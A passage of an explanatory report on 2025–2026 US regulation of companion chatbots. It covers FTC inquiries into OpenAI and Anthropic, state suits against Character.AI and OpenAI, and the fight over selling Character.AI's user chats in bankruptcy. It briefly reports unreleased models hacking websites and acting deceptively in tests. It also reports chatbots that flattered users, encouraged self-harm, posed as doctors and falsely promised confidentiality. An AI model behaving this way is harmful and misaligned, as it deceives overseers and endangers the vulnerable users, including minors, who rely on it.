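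The caution also reflects a wider policy. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, saying the case had unduly burdened innovation. Ferguson told senators in April 2026 that the agency must not become a "general all-purpose AI regulator" (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*). By then Holyoak had left, leaving Ferguson and Meador as the only commissioners. Better data could show them where children are being hurt, but it would not necessarily change how much they think the FTC should do about it.

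### The separate investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC opened a different kind of investigation while the study was still under way. In September 2026, after the *New York Post* broke the news, an agency spokesperson confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns* (2026). The investigation had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

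On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* that the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. The agency also planned to compel executives to testify, and Axios reported later that month that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

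These demands are separate from the 6(b) orders, although OpenAI received both. Anthropic is not part of the chatbot study. The new investigation concerns possible violations of consumer protection law and followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Children's use of companion chatbots is not its announced subject, although OpenAI's marketing and privacy documents could contain evidence about minors.

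The investigation is consistent with what Ferguson said in June, since the FTC can gather evidence without suing. But it shows that the agency can demand documents from a chatbot company over a suspected violation before its study ends. The FTC has not announced a similar investigation into what companion chatbots say to minors.

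## State lawsuits and the Character.AI bankruptcy, late 2025 to December 2026

While the FTC gathered answers from companies, states began suing chatbot makers. Before the lawsuits, in December 2025, 42 attorneys general from both parties issued another warning, urging more than a dozen technology companies to adopt stronger safeguards against sycophancy and delusional outputs, Bloomberg Government reported. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Delusional outputs are false or misleading replies, including ones that encourage a user's own delusions.

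The August letter had dealt mainly with sexual conversations with children, which few companies would defend. Sycophancy becomes dangerous when a chatbot agrees with a teen who sees no reason to live, but it is harder to regulate because agreeableness is part of what makes chatbots pleasant to use and no consumer law forbids flattery.

### Suits by Kentucky, Pennsylvania and Florida

A month later, on January 8, 2026, Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman sued Character Technologies and its two founders in Franklin Circuit Court. He relied on the state's Consumer Protection Act and Consumer Data Protection Act, among other laws, according to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). He asked the court to bar the company from false, misleading, deceptive or unfair practices in designing and promoting its app. The unfairness claim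 lets Coleman attack a harmful design even if nobody lied about it, an option Texas lacks. However, Kentucky's Consumer Protection Act defines "unfair" as unconscionable, which is a demanding test.

Coleman alleges that the app exposed children to sexual conduct, exploitation and substance abuse, and took advantage of their inability to tell real friends from artificial ones. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) summarizes his privacy claim, which alleges that the company did not get verifiable parental consent for children under 13, and that it used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model while concealing this. According to his complaint, the company's records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, of which more than 2.1 million had a declared age under 18. The company would therefore have trouble arguing that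 minors were rare among its users.

In a new filing that Reuters reported on October 8, Coleman alleged that the chatbots sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, while the case was still pending. In Garcia's case, the company had argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write, and it could make the same argument in Kentucky. A more practical answer to the request for a court order is that the company no longer offers minors open-ended chat.

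Pennsylvania used a different kind of law. On May 1, 2026, its State Board of Medicine filed a petition in the Commonwealth Court alleging that a Character.AI character had presented itself as a licensed medical doctor. The case resembles the Texas inquiry into fake therapists, but a medical board's job is to stop people from posing as doctors, whether or not a patient is harmed. Character.AI's usual disclaimer that its characters are fiction may therefore carry less weight with the board than in a consumer case. But the board would have to apply rules to software that legislators wrote for human impostors. The petition was still before the court in October, when other states attached it to a filing in the bankruptcy.

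In June 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier brought what MLex called a "wide-ranging" civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson expressed respect for the suit. The parties first disputed which court should hear it. The defendants took the case to federal court, but a federal judge in Fort Pierce sent Florida's consumer protection claims back to state court, as Dickerson reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). COPPA was apparently part of the dispute. A state can cite a federal standard as evidence of a deceptive or unfair practice without making its own case a federal one.

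The decision determined where Florida can argue its case but did not decide the merits. The safety training that OpenAI cited in the Raine case would help the company defend against a deception claim only if it had described the results of that training accurately.

After Kentucky sued, Joanna Forster, a partner at the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicted "a kind of crescendo effect" in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. She was partly right. Florida and later Texas sued OpenAI, but by mid-October only Kentucky's attorney general had sued Character.AI. The company's chief executive told the bankruptcy court that 46 states and territories were investigating it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a court notice in which the states gave one reason for not suing. They had been negotiating terms with the company but "could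 not reach agreement" before it went bankrupt.

In the same notice, the states wrote that several of them began investigating after a 2024 wrongful death suit whose details match Garcia's. This is more direct evidence of the Social Media Victims Law Center's influence than anything in the August 2025 letter or the FTC's documents. The states also attached the Texas families' complaint as an exhibit.

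### The end of open-ended chat for minors

On October 29, 2025, before any state had sued it, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by November 25. Such chat had been the main reason to use the app. Those users kept some other features, including an interactive fiction feature called Stories. According to Giella, the company described these as "extraordinary steps" and said they were more conservative than its competitors' measures in many respects.

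The company said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators. The timing supports this, since Texas had issued its civil investigative demands ten weeks earlier and the FTC had sent its order in September. Garcia's suit had been pending for a year, during which the company added safeguards but let teens keep chatting. The suits still mattered, because continuing to allow teen chat became legally riskier once Garcia's case could proceed and other families had sued. The company also had good reason to credit regulators in public, because plaintiffs could use any admission that their lawsuits had forced the change.

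New laws explain less of the company's decision to end teen chat. California's governor had signed a companion chatbot law on October 13, but it required safeguards for minors and did not ban them from chatting. Two senators introduced a federal bill to keep minors off AI companions on October 28, one day before the announcement. The company probably did not plan such a large change overnight, although it may have known that the bill was coming. Most likely, the lawsuits made teen chat expensive and the regulators' questions determined when the company ended it.

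The states objected in bankruptcy court that the restriction works only if the company correctly identifies a user as a minor, that users can get around it, and that it does not cover Stories. They also objected that it is voluntary, so a new owner could reverse it, a concern that became urgent once the app was for sale.

Legislatures can remove that choice by writing restrictions into law. By June 2026, more than 35 states had introduced or enacted targeted limits on companion chatbots, according to MLex, and states with specific rules for minors included California, Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Oregon and Washington. In August 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, D.C., objected that such laws form an ineffective patchwork. The objection has some merit, since a teen's protection depends on which state the teen lives in, and Republicans and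 Democrats have chosen conflicting ways to enforce the rules. The states reply that they cannot wait for Congress. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots in April, but its members acknowledged that the bill would be hard to pass. The patchwork is a good reason to pass a federal law, but a weaker reason to oppose state laws while no federal law exists.

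### Why the company filed, and what happens to the states' cases

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on October 12, 2026. In a sworn declaration, chief executive Colin Adams cited high legal costs, the company's struggle to become profitable, and potential investors' concern over litigation, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). The lawsuits and investigations contributed to the bankruptcy, but a profitable company might have survived them.

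A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company, including those brought by families. The Bankruptcy Code makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory laws. Kentucky can generally keep seeking an order against the company and a judgment for penalties, and Pennsylvania's board can probably rely on the same exception. But a state that wins money has to claim it in the bankruptcy alongside the other creditors. The pause does not normally protect the founders, whom Kentucky also sued.

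The sale is a bigger problem for these cases than the pause. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* says it is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims. A buyer would then get the app without liability for what its chatbots have already said. By the time Kentucky won an order requiring Character Technologies to change its chatbots, the company might have sold them. States could still sue the new owner over its own conduct, but they would have to file new cases.

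### The states' conditions

On October 14, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice telling the court and potential buyers what they expected from any sale. Texas did not sign, despite its own investigations of the company. Rijo (2026) counted nine conditions in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. The states wanted age assurance that relies on more than a birthday the user types in, limits on minors' open-ended chats, and the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers. They also wanted all users to be able to delete their data before a sale, and a ban on training models on chats unless users or their parents had validly agreed to that use.

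The notice did not block anything, but it was much more specific than the August 2025 letter. The states argued that a long chat history can reveal so much about a person's job, home and location that removing the name does not make it anonymous. They added that the company had probably recorded many minors as adults because it lacked adequate age checks from 2022 through 2025.

At first it was unclear whether the chats were for sale. Disney had offered $20 million for a license to some of the company's technology, in a deal that excluded users' data. But the company was also looking for buyers for its other assets, and the states complained that its paperwork had not made clear that it might sell the whole platform.

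### The dispute over a privacy ombudsman

The states asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, as did the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcy cases. The ombudsman is an independent person who advises the judge on how a sale would affect users' privacy and how the court could limit the damage, but who cannot veto a sale.

The law does not require an ombudsman in every bankruptcy sale. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) explains that the restriction on transferring personal information applies if the company's privacy policy prohibited giving it to unaffiliated parties on the day of the bankruptcy filing. The company must then follow that policy, or the court must hear from an ombudsman before it approves the sale. Character.AI argued that the law did not require an ombudsman because its policy allowed the transfer.

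Smalley reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026) that the US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on July 1, 2026, while looking for a buyer. The company had already stated in a version dated August 27, 2025 that it "may disclose certain information" in a sale of its assets, so the July update did not create that permission, although it may have widened it. The timing still invites suspicion because, under the bankruptcy rule, only the policy in force on the filing date counts.

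The states responded by citing another line from the policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the states called the planned sale a breach of that promise. The company can reconcile the two statements by saying that it does not routinely sell data but would transfer it if the business were sold. That reading probably satisfies the bankruptcy rule, which depends on whether the policy prohibited a transfer.

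Under consumer protection law, the issue is instead what the company led ordinary users to believe. The US Trustee quoted a Character.AI chatbot that called itself a "safe, confidential space" and said it would share nothing without the user's permission. A 14-year-old who wants to know whether a chat is private is more likely to ask the chatbot than to look for a clause about business transfers.

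Judge Brendan Shannon heard the dispute on October 30. He indicated he would overrule the states' and the US Trustee's objections to the sale rules, according to Rijo (2026) in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*. He did not require an ombudsman that day but strongly encouraged the company to consider one. The final rules moved the auction from November 23 to December 1, which gave the states another week to prepare.

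The court then ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, as the states had asked, and the US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert, as Nguyen announced for Oregon's attorney general in *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). The court received notice of her appointment on November 18, less than three weeks before the hearing on the sale. That is more than the seven days the law requires, but a short time to examine the chat histories and data practices of a company with millions of users.

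### The $10 million bid and the objection of November 20

By then the company had an opening bid for the app. On November 14 it selected Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a one-day-old company that offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. The signed contract required a court order transferring users' chats and account data without further consent and protecting the buyer from liability for "any user interactions" before the sale, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026). Character.AI's promises to the buyer about user consent and age checks expired when the sale closed. The buyer did not commit in the contract to following any privacy or safety rules afterward.

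A coalition that had grown to 42 attorneys general objected on November 20. They said the buyer would receive chats about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, along with users' IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had assigned to some of them. The buyer would not have to honor requests to delete any of it. The attorneys general asked Judge Shannon to exclude from the sale certain categories of sensitive data and the AI models the company had trained on them.

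The request about models matters because deleting a chat does not remove what a model has learned from it. The attorneys general cited cases in which the FTC made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data. In 2022, for example, WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy models built with personal information from children under 13. Jones argues that Judge Shannon could apply the same remedy and should pause the sale until Character.AI can show where its training data came from. The company told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of its data sources, so checking them should be possible.

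The comparison has limits. The FTC obtained the WW order in an enforcement case about children's privacy, but no court has found that Character.AI trained its models illegally. A bankruptcy judge also has to consider creditors, who would get less if the company could not sell its models. The company said it was short of cash and could not afford a much longer process. If it ran out of money before finding a buyer, users could lose the service while their chats remained on its servers.

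The buyer's identity was easier to resolve. Character.AI disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was backing Smirks and Pangs, and the US Trustee and the ombudsman withdrew their objections to its role as opening bidder. Judge Shannon approved that role on November 24, which let the auction go ahead but did not approve the sale.

### The auction and the sale hearing

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on December 1 with a much higher bid. The company valued the bid at more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration" in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its license for the original $20 million.

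Character.AI also announced that it would not transfer the accounts of users under 18, or any associated data, to Smirks and Pangs. This was a substantial concession on the states' most serious complaint. The company did not attribute the decision to the states, but it had faced weeks of objections and bad press about selling children's chats, and the ombudsman was reviewing the sale.

The exclusion protects only users the company identifies as minors, so the chats of minors who registered as adults could still go to the buyer. It also does not remove whatever the models learned from minors' conversations, and the models are part of the sale.

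Adults' chats will move with the app. Character.AI says this is not a sale to a data broker and that the transfer lets people keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. That benefits people who want to keep using the app, but it does not explain why someone who stopped using it in 2024 should have their conversations passed to a new owner without being asked. The company says Smirks and Pangs is committed to high safety and privacy standards, but its announcement did not mention any binding rules on what the buyer may do with the chats.

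Judge Shannon still has to approve both sales. He has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete the sales around December 31.
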